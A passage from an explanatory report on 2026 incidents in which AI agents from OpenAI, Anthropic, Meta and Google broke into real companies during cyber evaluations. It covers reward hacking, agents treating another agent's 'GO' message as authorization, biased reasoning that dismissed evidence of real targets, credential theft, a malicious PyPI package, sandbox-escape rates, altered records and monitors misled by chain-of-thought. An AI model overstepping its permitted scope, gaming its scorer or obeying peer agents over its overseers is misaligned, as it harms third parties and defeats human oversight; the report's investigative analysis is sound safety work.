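| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
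| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The scorer was the main motive for about 60% of them, and solutions or records of other attempts were the main motive for about 30%. The researchers did not have time to check these labels closely, so small differences between the rows mean little.

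Many agents had no clear plan for what to do with Hugging Face's data. JAN183411, the first agent to run its own command on the company's machines, reasoned that even records of failed attempts "could have novel exploration". PHASEONE10841's successor hoped that Hugging Face might host the programs the agents had to attack, but seemed to lose interest when other agents found no sign of this.

At about 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment. All eleven main coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified had stopped by early that day, more than a day before Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents. The researchers think an outside process ended the runs but do not know what it was.

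### Where the two reports differ

According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI's 37-page report describes the whole incident, while the 91-page report by METR and Redwood focuses on how the agents collaborated.

In its technical report, OpenAI writes that the agents tried to cheat by finding solutions online, and it treats the attack as an attempt to steal answers. Wijk and colleagues conclude instead that the agents cared more about understanding the scorer than about stealing answers. In its blog post, published the same day, OpenAI comes close to their view. It writes that in many cases agents were still attacking Hugging Face days after they had the right flag, because of what they believed about the scorer.

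The scorer explanation fits the evidence better, since an agent that already has a flag has no reason to steal it. The two motives overlap, though, because a record of someone else's successful attempt could show both a legitimate solution and how the scorer had judged it. Most agents in the sample wanted both. Storing the answers more securely would not have removed the motive of agents that were looking for the scorer's code.

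Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that refused to take part at all, while OpenAI quotes several. Some agents also altered parts of their own records, and the reports differ on how much this affected the logs.

### OpenAI's four causes

OpenAI names four patterns of misalignment behind the attack: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorized communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. It reviewed chains of thought from earlier training runs to trace these patterns, using monitors it had adjusted to recognize what happened in July.

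OpenAI found examples of reward hacking in the training of the models involved. One agent had to recreate a piece of software that it could test but not see. It found a weakness in the test setup, reached the original program and copied it into its answer. It considered whether this was allowed, decided "We just need solve. Fine" and received a high reward. In another case, an agent had to make a social media post show a certain time but had no tool for setting it, so it gained full control of its environment and changed the time. OpenAI reports that this kind of probing became more common during one training run that contributed to the internal research model.

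An experiment on an older model supports the idea that training can give a model a strong interest in its grader. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behavior, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader rewarded one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions were more likely to do what the grader rewarded.

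The July agents also set aside explicit instructions in order to satisfy a scorer, one that they had inferred from a paper and that didn't exist. But we can't conclude from the o3 study that the same tendency drove them. A model that cared only about its own score would also have had no reason to help strangers with theirs, unless it had given up on its own task or expected something in return.

The evidence for persistence is that the agents rarely gave up and used the board more as difficulty and reasoning increased. The internal research model's persistence is useful for long jobs. But on an impossible task, every legitimate approach fails, and a model that keeps trying has only illegitimate ones left. OpenAI's blog post describes such tasks as "without a safe exit".

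OpenAI trains its models to delegate work to other agents through an official tool. It believes that some of them generalized from this and looked for other agents to work with even when the tool was switched off. During training, an agent would leave a note in a shared system, often as a reminder to itself, and other agents would find it and detect that they were not the only ones there. The rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly constant during the training run that OpenAI examined, but serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply.

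One exchange shows the fourth cause most clearly. An agent was about to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems but stopped, reasoning that its task did not cover an outside company. Another agent then posted GO on the board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent wrote "GO authorization arrived!" and carried on, although no person had authorized anything. A researcher told Wijk and colleagues that agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases, which may be why they treated messages from strangers as instructions.

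These explanations are plausible and fit together, but the evidence for them is mostly correlational. OpenAI does not describe rerunning the evaluation without the impossible tasks, or without the message board, to see whether the attacks would stop. OpenAI also studied its own training data, and the outside team had no mandate to investigate how the behavior arose in training, so nobody independent has checked that part of the account.

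### Agents that objected

In a sample of transcripts that Wijk and colleagues searched, agents often wrote that they understood they were doing something unintended. The researchers found no agent that had concluded that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of its task. One agent summed up its reasons for ignoring the limits as "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

A few agents refused. One recognized another agent's uploads to Hugging Face as malicious and decided to stay away. OpenAI quotes one that called the activity on the board "clearly unethical" and another that wrote "We should not". Others took part but refused to go further at some point. One could have restarted or deleted Hugging Face's machines but held back because of the "huge ethical risks", though it went on using stolen credentials.

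In one case the agents used the board to enforce a limit. One agent had found a way to send email from the Modal customer's container and considered emailing the owner of a restricted dataset to ask for access. It asked the other agents to consent or veto. Agent 38148c vetoed the plan as social engineering, which means manipulating people to gain access, and the first agent dropped it. Agent 38148c had itself taken part in the break-in, finding the tokens and working out how to make Hugging Face's machine disclose its data.

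None of the agents warned a human. In all the transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered it. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to reach anyone, though they did not look for one. Some raised their concerns on the message board instead.

The attack is evidence of misalignment as well as weak security, because so many agents recognized the limits of their task and went beyond them. Most were still trying to pass a test or help others pass, so the attack does not show agents with a long-term agenda of their own. A few had partly moved away from that goal and were collecting credentials and access because these might be useful to the group. One noted that it and the others had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary".

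### The hundredfold claim

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. OpenAI's blog post says this tendency "can drop over 100x" under ChatGPT's harness (the program that runs a model and its tools) and system prompt (standing instructions to the model). In the technical report, OpenAI gives a similar figure for Codex, its coding agent, and calls those experiments preliminary.

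The result is encouraging because it suggests that the behavior depends heavily on how OpenAI sets up and instructs the model. OpenAI's system prompts for Codex encourage the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions. Unlike a filter, such a prompt need not hide a model's hacking ability, so OpenAI could perhaps have used one in the July tests.

But OpenAI gives only a ratio, without the underlying rates. If half of all agents attacked infrastructure under the test settings, a hundredfold reduction would leave one in 200, or 100 agents in a run of 20,000. A few might be enough, since in July a single agent found the tokens and posted them for the others.

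OpenAI also does not say which model it tested or whether the test included messages from other agents. That is a serious gap, because the GO message shows how easily another agent could overcome a model's doubts. The claim is also about settings in OpenAI's products that were absent from the research systems where the attack originated.

### The terms of the outside investigation

OpenAI decided what the METR and Redwood researchers could investigate. It set the period as June 26 to July 13, which excluded the first message boards in May and the worst breach of its own systems on July 19. Almost all of the data came from July 7 or later. OpenAI and the researchers agreed on seven questions, including one from OpenAI about whether ExploitGym contributed to the behavior.

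Shortly after OpenAI's first statement, METR called on AI companies to log such incidents and open the most serious ones to deeper investigation, with a focus on the agents' underlying "motives", according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The August investigation left out three topics that METR had proposed: whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behavior.

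The researchers could not run the internal research model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, according to an update to its *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident* (2026). The researchers could read what the agents had written but could not test whether the same model would behave differently under other conditions.

By the second visit, the researchers had about 285 transcripts, all selected by OpenAI. They suspected that these covered less than half of the attack, and OpenAI checked and estimated about 30%. OpenAI then gave them a much larger set, which it selected with a simple search for agents that had used the board. To test this set, the researchers picked 100 messages at random and found the exact action behind 93 of them. The final data therefore seem nearly complete for the main board between July 7 and 13.

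Many of the transcripts were very long, so the researchers used AI models to read most of them, with about $400,000 in computing credits that OpenAI provided free. The main model was GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes that the researchers did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. When an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with an innocent description, GPT-5.6 Sol's summary did not make the deception clear. The researchers did not catch the model lying, but they are not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

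OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' chains of thought, down from more than 100 in the private version, and the researchers paraphrased others. They write that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

Critics on LessWrong objected to these terms. One said the team was far too small and the scope far too narrow. This critic thought that having a model investigate an incident it had taken part in might be fine for now, but would be unacceptable if models really are scheming and cooperating with one another. A second argued that the report was not independent in any sense, because OpenAI could edit it and could decline to invite the researchers back. This critic wanted the kind of access to companies that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates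 US plane crashes. Both blamed OpenAI's restrictions, and the second praised the researchers' work. A third commenter thought the report was much better than having only OpenAI's version.

Wijk and colleagues address this kind of criticism in a footnote to the report. They write that METR's work depends on good relationships with AI companies, and that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They acknowledge that these concerns influenced their judgment during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their claims and conclusions. They took no payment from OpenAI beyond the computing credits.

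The critics are partly right, since this means the relationship affected how the report was written. That influence is less of a problem for the central findings, many of which are unflattering to OpenAI. METR reports that one of its employees and a Redwood employee later spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring misaligned models and found several new vulnerabilities. The August report did not end their access, but they still needed OpenAI's permission.

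## Anthropic's models break into three organizations during tests

OpenAI's July 21 statement led Anthropic to check transcripts of its own hacking tests for signs that Claude, its family of models, had reached the internet from environments that should have been sealed off. Anthropic began the check on July 23, found possible cases that day, and stopped the tests. By July 24 it had identified three incidents in which Claude had broken into a real organization's systems.

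Anthropic contacted the organizations on July 27 and announced the incidents on July 30. It had reached two of the three by then, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) mainly blamed the way the tests had been set up. The company withdrew that conclusion in a much longer assessment published on September 9, which also added a fourth incident.

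### Six runs in 141,006

The July review covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Six of them, or about one in 23,500, ended in a break-in. Before July, Anthropic had generally run automated checks on only a sample of its test transcripts. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six.

The rate doesn't show how likely Claude is to attack a real company once it finds one. Calculating that would require the number of runs in which the connection was open and Claude came across an outside system, which Anthropic has not published. Four of the six runs were attempts at the same task, and all four hit the same company.

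In August, while gathering material for METR, Anthropic found a batch of transcripts that its search had missed. They included the fourth incident, which brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic reports that this scan found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. A month later, the company disclosed the false tip sent to Philadelphia police on July 18.

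### The open connection

All four incidents happened in environments built by Irregular, an outside testing company whose evaluations were also involved in the Meta and Google cases. Each was a capture-the-flag exercise with reduced safeguards, though the models kept their ordinary safety training. Claude was told it had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which neither company noticed until the July review. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* includes a correction stating that, according to Anthropic, the models did not "escape", since they already had internet access.

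The false statement made it harder for the models to interpret what they found. A model that is told it is offline and then loads a website can conclude either that its instructions are wrong or that the website is part of the exercise. Assuming the website is part of the exercise is a reasonable first guess, since testers often make practice targets look realistic. The instructions also didn't specify which systems the model was allowed to attack.

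### Claude Opus 4.7 attacks a company with the same name

Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a particular user of a fictional company's chat application. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model took about 1,800 actions against the practice target without success. It then looked for anything else that belonged to the company and found a real business with a nearly identical name.

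The model exploited weaknesses in the business's live application, downloaded the email addresses of all its users, read their data and chat histories, and deleted a user's account. It stopped when the application no longer responded. Anthropic's July report describes stolen credentials and access to several hundred rows of data, which Anthropic considered the most serious impact of the three incidents, but does not mention the deletion.

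Opus 4.7 eventually recognized that the system was real in all four runs, but it never stopped for that reason. In two of the runs, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise.

### Claude Mythos 5 publishes a harmful package

Claude Mythos 5 was attacking a different fictional company when it found a document telling the company's staff to install a certain software package. The package did not exist on PyPI, the public registry most people use to install Python software. Mythos 5 decided to publish a harmful package under that name and wait for the company to install it. Anthropic thinks this may have been the exercise's intended solution.

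The model needed an email address to register with PyPI, and it looked for a phone number so it could get one. It took more than a thousand actions trying to solve this problem. At one point it tried to use credentials for payment services and searched for cryptocurrency to pay for a number. It eventually found a free email provider that PyPI accepted.

PyPI removed the package within an hour, but by then 15 real systems had installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that automatically test new packages, so the package may not have reached any ordinary users. One company's scanner leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to enter that company's live database. The model was preparing another harmful package when its session ran out.

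Anthropic's July report does not name the package and credits PyPI's own security systems with removing it. In *Edition 14*, the journalist Hakan (2026) links to his news story about the case, which credits a man in Vienna with stopping it. He also confirms that an outsider had correctly identified the package.

Early in the run, Mythos 5 noticed signs of the real internet and wrote that publishing the package there would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then decided that the environment was staged, because it did not recognize the organizations that had issued the websites' genuine security certificates and because the date was 2026. When the security scanners installed its package, it treated them as scripted actors in the exercise.

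### An internal model stops its attack

The third model was an unreleased research model, about as capable as Mythos 5. It was working on its practice target as intended when the test environment automatically shut the target down after 24 hours. While looking for the target, the model reached the public internet and tested at length whether what it saw was real. It concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet.

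The model scanned about 9,000 targets and concluded that the machines near its own target belonged to other contestants. It tried to enter several and got into one, using exposed passwords and other basic weaknesses. It downloaded files from that machine and installed a script to control it remotely. Later it recognized the name of a real company, declared the system out of scope and ended the attack. Anthropic first reported in its September assessment that the model had penetrated several neighboring systems, but corrected this to one the next day.

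### The incident that the first search missed

The fourth incident was the earliest, happening in January 2026, although AP's timeline dates Anthropic's cases from April. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reported it after Anthropic published its September assessment. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own practice target by giving it a network address another machine was using.

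The model recognized that it could no longer complete the task and used a command to abort, but the command did not work because Anthropic's test software was also misconfigured. The model tried to give up seven more times. In between, it explored its surroundings, found the open connection and reached a third party's machine. It gained administrator access with a password it found in a file, changed the system's settings and read one person's personal information. It stopped when its budget ran out.

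The first public statement came three to four months after the incident for the earliest of the July cases, and about eight months after for this one.

### Operational failure or misalignment

In July Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A good deal supports this description. The company still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been sealed as intended. Unlike OpenAI's agents, the models did not have to break out of anything. Each worked alone, kept trying to solve its assigned exercise and did not try to hide what it had done.

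Some of Anthropic's later experiments also suggest that better instructions would have helped. The company reran models from points in the original transcripts, sometimes after editing what the models had seen. Without edits, Opus 4.7 acted against the real company in about 69% of reruns. When the application displayed a notice forbidding access, the figure fell to about 23%, and most of those actions only read data. An explicit message from the operator reduced the figure to zero.

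The internal model responded just as strongly when Anthropic told it that it could end a broken task without penalty. It always ended the task within four turns of losing its target. The January incident best supports Anthropic's July explanation, because the model involved tried to stop eight times and the test software prevented it. Anthropic had not yet found that incident when it gave the explanation.

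But Opus 4.7 knew that the company was real, so a false belief about the internet cannot explain what it did. When Anthropic asked the model during the attack whether it had authorization, it said yes 75% of the time. When Anthropic then asked who had authorized it, the model always admitted that it had no permission. In reruns of key moments, it brought up authorization on its own only 1.5% of the time.

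The evidence against Mythos 5 is stronger. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each result from the transcript in isolation, and they classified 79% of the results as coming from real systems. Mythos 5 had clearly identified only about 1% as real during the incident. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning because the model interpreted the same evidence differently once it had a plan to justify.

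Anthropic then reran Mythos 5 from just before the model committed to publishing the package, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. Its behavior barely changed, and it still acted outside the sandbox in about 45% of reruns. It abandoned its original route only when the edited output included an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet. Anthropic calls this willingness to risk harm for the sake of a task "recklessness".

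It is less certain that Mythos 5 privately knew the truth. It admitted possible harm in 27% of answers when Anthropic described the question as a private note, and in 13% otherwise. Tools that try to read a model's internal state also found hints of unspoken doubt. Anthropic considers those readings inconclusive, partly because the tools can produce made-up explanations.

On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Mythos 5 had also misbehaved in the institute's hacking tests. AISI had deliberately switched on internet access for those tests, which makes it hard to blame everything on a misconfiguration. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organizations in nine of 43 runs, or about one in five. The figure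 of one in 23,500 is therefore a poor guide to how a model behaves when it has a working connection and a reason to use it. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving harmful code.

Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. One practiced on tasks designed to teach limits, such as impossible tasks where the model earns a reward only for accepting failure. Anthropic released the other version, which did somewhat worse on alignment tests but which employees said was more usable. The company now says that leaving out those tasks was a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment, though it did not find a single root cause.

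By September, Anthropic had concluded that its claims about what Claude believed were too strong because they were based only on what Claude wrote. It does not regard biased reasoning or recklessness as new kinds of failure, and had described milder examples before. Such failures were not unique to Anthropic. The Decoder reports that METR, using information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had documented 44 incidents in May 2026 in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

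noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* argued that Anthropic had contradicted its July explanation. Kok Tin Gan, who runs the cybersecurity firm NyxLab, told AP in July that people should not be surprised when an AI allowed to choose its own methods exceeds its intended scope. He recommended tighter control over what agents may do and which actions need approval. The law firm Lowenstein cautioned that two companies' disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern, but said they showed that the risk was no longer hypothetical.

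The July conclusion correctly explains how the models reached real companies, but its explanation of why they attacked them is much weaker, especially for Mythos 5. The later evidence is limited because Anthropic ran the experiments on its own models and relied heavily on AI models to grade the results. Anthropic has released the Mythos 5 transcript so that others can check that part of the analysis.

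### Whether newer models behave better

Anthropic said in July that only the newest of the three models stopped when it identified its target as real. The company wrote that this was consistent with more advanced models responding better, but that it needed more tests to be confident.

The incidents aren't enough to settle this. The three models had different tasks and saw different evidence, and two of them appear in only one run each. When Anthropic reran the internal model from the point where it had stopped, it stopped again within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If the original run had gone like most of the reruns, the July report would have had no example of good behavior.

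Anthropic later built simulated tests and ran eight models through them. One was a hacking task with no solution inside the permitted area. Another was a set of programming jobs that a model could not finish without probing its sandbox or breaking out of it. The table lists the models from oldest to newest and shows how often each took a severely harmful action in the first test and tried to leave its sandbox in the second.

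| Model | Severely harmful action | Tried to leave sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The sandbox results show an improvement, apart from Mythos 5, but the hacking results don't. In the hacking tests, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did far better than Mythos 5 but worse than Opus 4.7, the model that attacked a company it knew to be real. Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 performed worst in all its replications, although in its own figures Sonnet 4.6 left the sandbox more often.

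These percentages are rough. The AI system that ran the tests tried to provoke bad behavior, which probably raised the rates. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated. We don't know whether they would be more careful on the real internet. The AISI case is similarly uncertain. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they could tell they were being tested.

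### What Anthropic changed

By August 31, Anthropic had resumed both its internal hacking tests and those run by outside partners. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a monitor now checks these tests for models that probe their sandbox or unexpectedly reach the internet. The monitor blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The company has also moved its riskiest internal hacking tests to stronger sandboxes.

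Outside organizations that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards must now commit to certain practices. Their sandboxes should have no internet access by default, and they should verify this before every evaluation. They should also confirm that each task has a solution. Instructions must list what the agent may and may not touch. They must also phrase limits as orders, such as "You should not access the internet," because a statement like "You do not have internet access" may be false if someone has left a connection open.

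These rules address the faults in all four incidents, but written limits may become less effective over a long run. In one experiment, Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 to stay within the systems named in its task. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came right before its next action, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns after the reminder. The original run lasted almost 1,900 actions.

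Anthropic tested several monitors on the July incidents. The new blocking monitors caught the behavior reliably, though the company had built them with these cases in mind. A separate monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. Without that reasoning, it flagged about half. For the internal model, however, the same monitor probably needed the reasoning to detect any harm. Because written reasoning can mislead a monitor, OpenAI's confidence that chain-of-thought monitors would have caught the Hugging Face attack deserves some caution.

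Anthropic also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and expanded the training meant to teach models when to stop. Even before the incidents, it had been removing tasks that reward cheating. To test the effect of such tasks, it trained a version of Opus 4.8 on 80 flawed environments from its own training. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, that version carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of the eight models in the table ever did. This supports OpenAI's view that reward hacking in training contributed to the real attack.

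### The independent review by METR

Anthropic said in July that it was discussing an outside review with METR, and by September the two had signed an agreement. It gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information. As written, this access is broader than what OpenAI allowed in August, when it limited METR's researchers to less than three weeks of events. The first term is eight weeks, and they can extend it.

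As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published findings from this investigation. Its other recent work on Anthropic is easy to mistake for those findings. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed what the company had written about misalignment in August. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on that report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither. In November, METR (2026) published a summary of its tests of how well a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, can do AI research.

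## Meta's and Google's models break into companies during tests

Irregular, the contractor that built the test environments in the Anthropic cases, also tests models for other AI companies. Within about seven weeks of Anthropic's July announcement, OpenAI, Meta and Google each confirmed that their models had broken into real systems during Irregular's tests. AP's timeline includes the Meta and Google cases but not OpenAI's, which OpenAI announced on August 4 and describes as separate from the Hugging Face attack.

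### What Meta confirmed

Meta confirmed its case on August 5, after the technology news site The Information reported it. According to Reuters' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (2026), Meta said a misconfiguration by Irregular had given one of Meta's models internet access during an evaluation. The model then exploited a security flaw in another company's service. Meta said it was investigating.

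The more specific details come from unnamed sources. The Information identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1, which Meta had promoted as its most capable model for coding and work as an agent. One source also said the model had made changes inside the victim's systems. That would be more serious than only reading data, but the source's account does not include what the changes were or whether they did damage. According to an entry on the AI Incident Database's *Muse Spark 1.1* page, Meta had not publicly confirmed the model's name or the other details.

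The misconfiguration had already left the internet connection open, though Ortutay writes in AP's timeline that the model reached the internet "on its own", which could suggest an escape.

Meta promised a "full retrospective" once it had all the facts, according to *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* (Osmonbekov, 2026). AP's October 10 entry still contained only the August statements, which suggests that Meta had published nothing fuller by then. The case is good evidence of a containment failure, but without the model's transcript, outsiders can't tell whether the model mistook the service for part of the exercise or knew that it was real.

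### Gemini and the three companies

On September 18, after The Wall Street Journal inquired, Google confirmed that Gemini had broken into three companies in May. The exercise resembled Anthropic's. Citing the Journal, Sabin (2026) explains in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Gemini had to retrieve information from the software of a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. In one case, the model guessed passwords until it got into a protected system. In the other two, it found credentials in a public repository and used them.

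News reports don't say which version of Gemini was involved, so it is hard to compare its behavior with that of Google's other models. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that Gemini took no information from the systems it entered. Irregular told the Journal that someone had left internet access available by mistake, so Gemini did not have to break out of a sandbox to get online. Some headlines still described a breakout, including *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies* (Kitson, 2026).

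The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google had known about the episode since the end of July and decided it did not need to tell the public. It did contact the affected companies. Google said it did not consider this misalignment and called it a case of "mistaken identity". Heather Adkins, its vice president of security engineering, said that Gemini mistook the websites for part of the test and stopped in all three instances. She said the model "acted appropriately", according to Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026), which summarizes reporting by The Verge.

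What Gemini believed at the time is a poor reason for staying silent, because a company whose password it guessed was still broken into. Google's rule also lets a developer judge its own model and then use that judgment to justify withholding the facts others would need to check it.

Google may still be right about the model. Stopping after recognizing a real company is much better than carrying on, as Claude Opus 4.7 did. But Anthropic also blamed operational mistakes at first, and changed its mind after running its own experiments. The reports on Google's case mention no such experiments. According to Adkins, Gemini stopped after it had gained access, so its caution limited the harm but didn't prevent the break-ins.

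### The test that several companies shared

Irregular has offices in Israel and the United States, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). AI developers hire it to find out how dangerous their models would be if a hacker used them. In December 2025, for example, Irregular described a cryptography puzzle it had used to test OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

Irregular gave its own account of the incidents on August 14 in *Addressing Recent Incidents*. The company wrote that testing a model before release usually takes at least thousands of simulations, covering the new model and at least one other for comparison, and that the developer typically expects results within 48 to 72 hours.

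Irregular's account focuses on one evaluation, which simulated a malicious employee at a medium-sized company. The model had to help this employee get into a production database (one used for a business's live service) and take sensitive data unnoticed. Irregular's engineers invented the company's name. They normally check that such names don't belong to real businesses, but their check missed that this one matched a real website's domain.

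The instructions gave the model the company's name and the internal network addresses of the simulated target. In nearly all runs, the model stayed at those addresses. In a handful, it went to the real domain instead, which it could attack because the internet connection was open. Models exploited weaknesses, took credentials and got into a production database. One model moved on to a different website with a similar name, where it found publicly posted credentials.

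OpenAI's case fits this description. In its statement on third-party cyber evaluations, OpenAI (2026) writes that testers had told the model it had no internet access. The model mistook a real website for the simulated one, attacked it through what appeared to be a basic weakness, and then operated the site with credentials it had found. Irregular was still investigating but had found no effect beyond the site's data.

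Irregular also writes that different models targeted the same domain and that the incident involved "a few" of its customers. Some of the victims the AI companies announced separately may therefore be the same business. Adding up the companies' figures could overstate the number of organizations the models broke into, but not the number of break-ins.

### Whether it was all one incident

Irregular says that the public disclosures all concern one issue in a single evaluation scenario and are "not materially separate incidents". If that is right, the cases look much less like a trend. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) draws this conclusion, arguing that one badly configured test is a matter of managing a supplier and doesn't show what models can do in the way that four companies losing control of four models would.

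The cases all involved the open connection, but they did not all involve the single scenario. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was attacking a different fictional company when it published a harmful package, and Anthropic's internal model was searching for a target that had shut down. Neither attack began with a name that matched a real company's. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, made a related objection in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. He said that a shared root cause does not make several incidents a single incident, and that Irregular's post "trades on that ambiguity".

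Irregular also argues that the affair reveals nothing notable about any particular model, because the real website lacked several common protections and most leading models would have found it easy to attack. This is a fair point about the models' ability but a weaker one about their judgment, since an easy target doesn't explain why a model attacked something other than the addresses in its instructions.

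The open connection does not explain everything either. Irregular wrote in August that the models mainly believed they were in a simulation, but Opus 4.7 did not believe this by the end of its runs. The OpenAI, Meta and Google models may have really believed it, but the only public evidence is the companies' own descriptions.

Irregular says this happens in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. That is consistent with Anthropic's figure of one in 23,500, and it is limited in the same way as evidence of how models behave.

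### Who told whom, and when

Anthropic found the break-ins in its own transcripts and notified Irregular, the testing contractor, on July 27, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Irregular then told its other customers within days. It had thus missed intrusions in its own tests for months, including Google's from May, until Anthropic pointed some out. Constantin's article says Irregular informed four AI companies in late July, but in Anthropic's case, Anthropic informed Irregular.

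| Company | How it learned of the break-ins | First public statement | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its own review, from July 23 | July 30 | 7 days |
| OpenAI | Irregular, July 29 | August 4 | 6 days |
| Meta | Irregular, late July | August 5 | About a week |
| Google | Irregular, late July | September 18 | About 7 weeks |

About four months passed between Google's incident and the first public statement about it. Google was unaware of the incident for more than half of that time.

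In early August a reporter asked Irregular whether the flaw had affected clients other than Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. A spokesperson said the investigation was continuing and the company could not go into details, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. Irregular later said that by then it had already notified all the relevant AI companies, including Google.

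Irregular's August 14 post is harder to defend. Irregular said there that it had timed the report to follow public comments from "all relevant customers", but Google had not commented publicly and would not do so for another five weeks. A contractor may well have a duty to keep a client's secrets, and Irregular could have said so. Instead, readers of the post would have concluded that every company involved had already commented.

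### Responsibility for a contracted test

The companies explain the open connection differently. Meta attributed it to a misconfiguration by Irregular. Anthropic called it a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, implying that both had a part in it. A person familiar with the matter told Sabin that the AI companies and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, which is closer to Anthropic's version. The same account describes the evaluations as "typically internet-enabled", but OpenAI writes that its tests with Irregular were supposed to be isolated.

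This disagreement matters because Irregular sometimes wants its tests online. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* reports that the company argues, as part of its defense, that real attackers use the internet, so a test without it may understate what a model could do for them. The argument is reasonable, but it also means no client could safely assume a sandbox was offline without asking.

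Irregular is most directly responsible for the choice of name and for running an environment with an unintended opening. The AI companies supplied models with reduced safeguards, so they knew how much depended on the sandbox. Either side could have found the fault before the run by trying to load an ordinary web page from inside the sandbox. Neither Irregular nor OpenAI says in its account of the incidents whose job it was to check.

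A developer also remains responsible for its model's behavior, which a contractor can't fix by configuring a network. Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, told Osmonbekov that she was "taken aback" by how long the developers took to detect the behavior, and criticized them for not watching their models in real time. Irregular was running the tests in the Meta and Anthropic cases she was discussing, but the developers could have required live monitoring.

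Clients also influence the quality of testing in less visible ways. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found that outside evaluators often get limited access to models, limited information and little time. Irregular, for example, had two or three days for thousands of simulations. Such deadlines leave little time to read long transcripts before the results are due, though nobody has shown that haste caused the open connection.

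Because four competing developers used the same contractor, Irregular's mistakes affected all of them, and none noticed until late July. But sharing a contractor also meant that once Anthropic noticed the problem, Irregular could warn the others quickly. That would have been harder if each developer had built its own version of the test.

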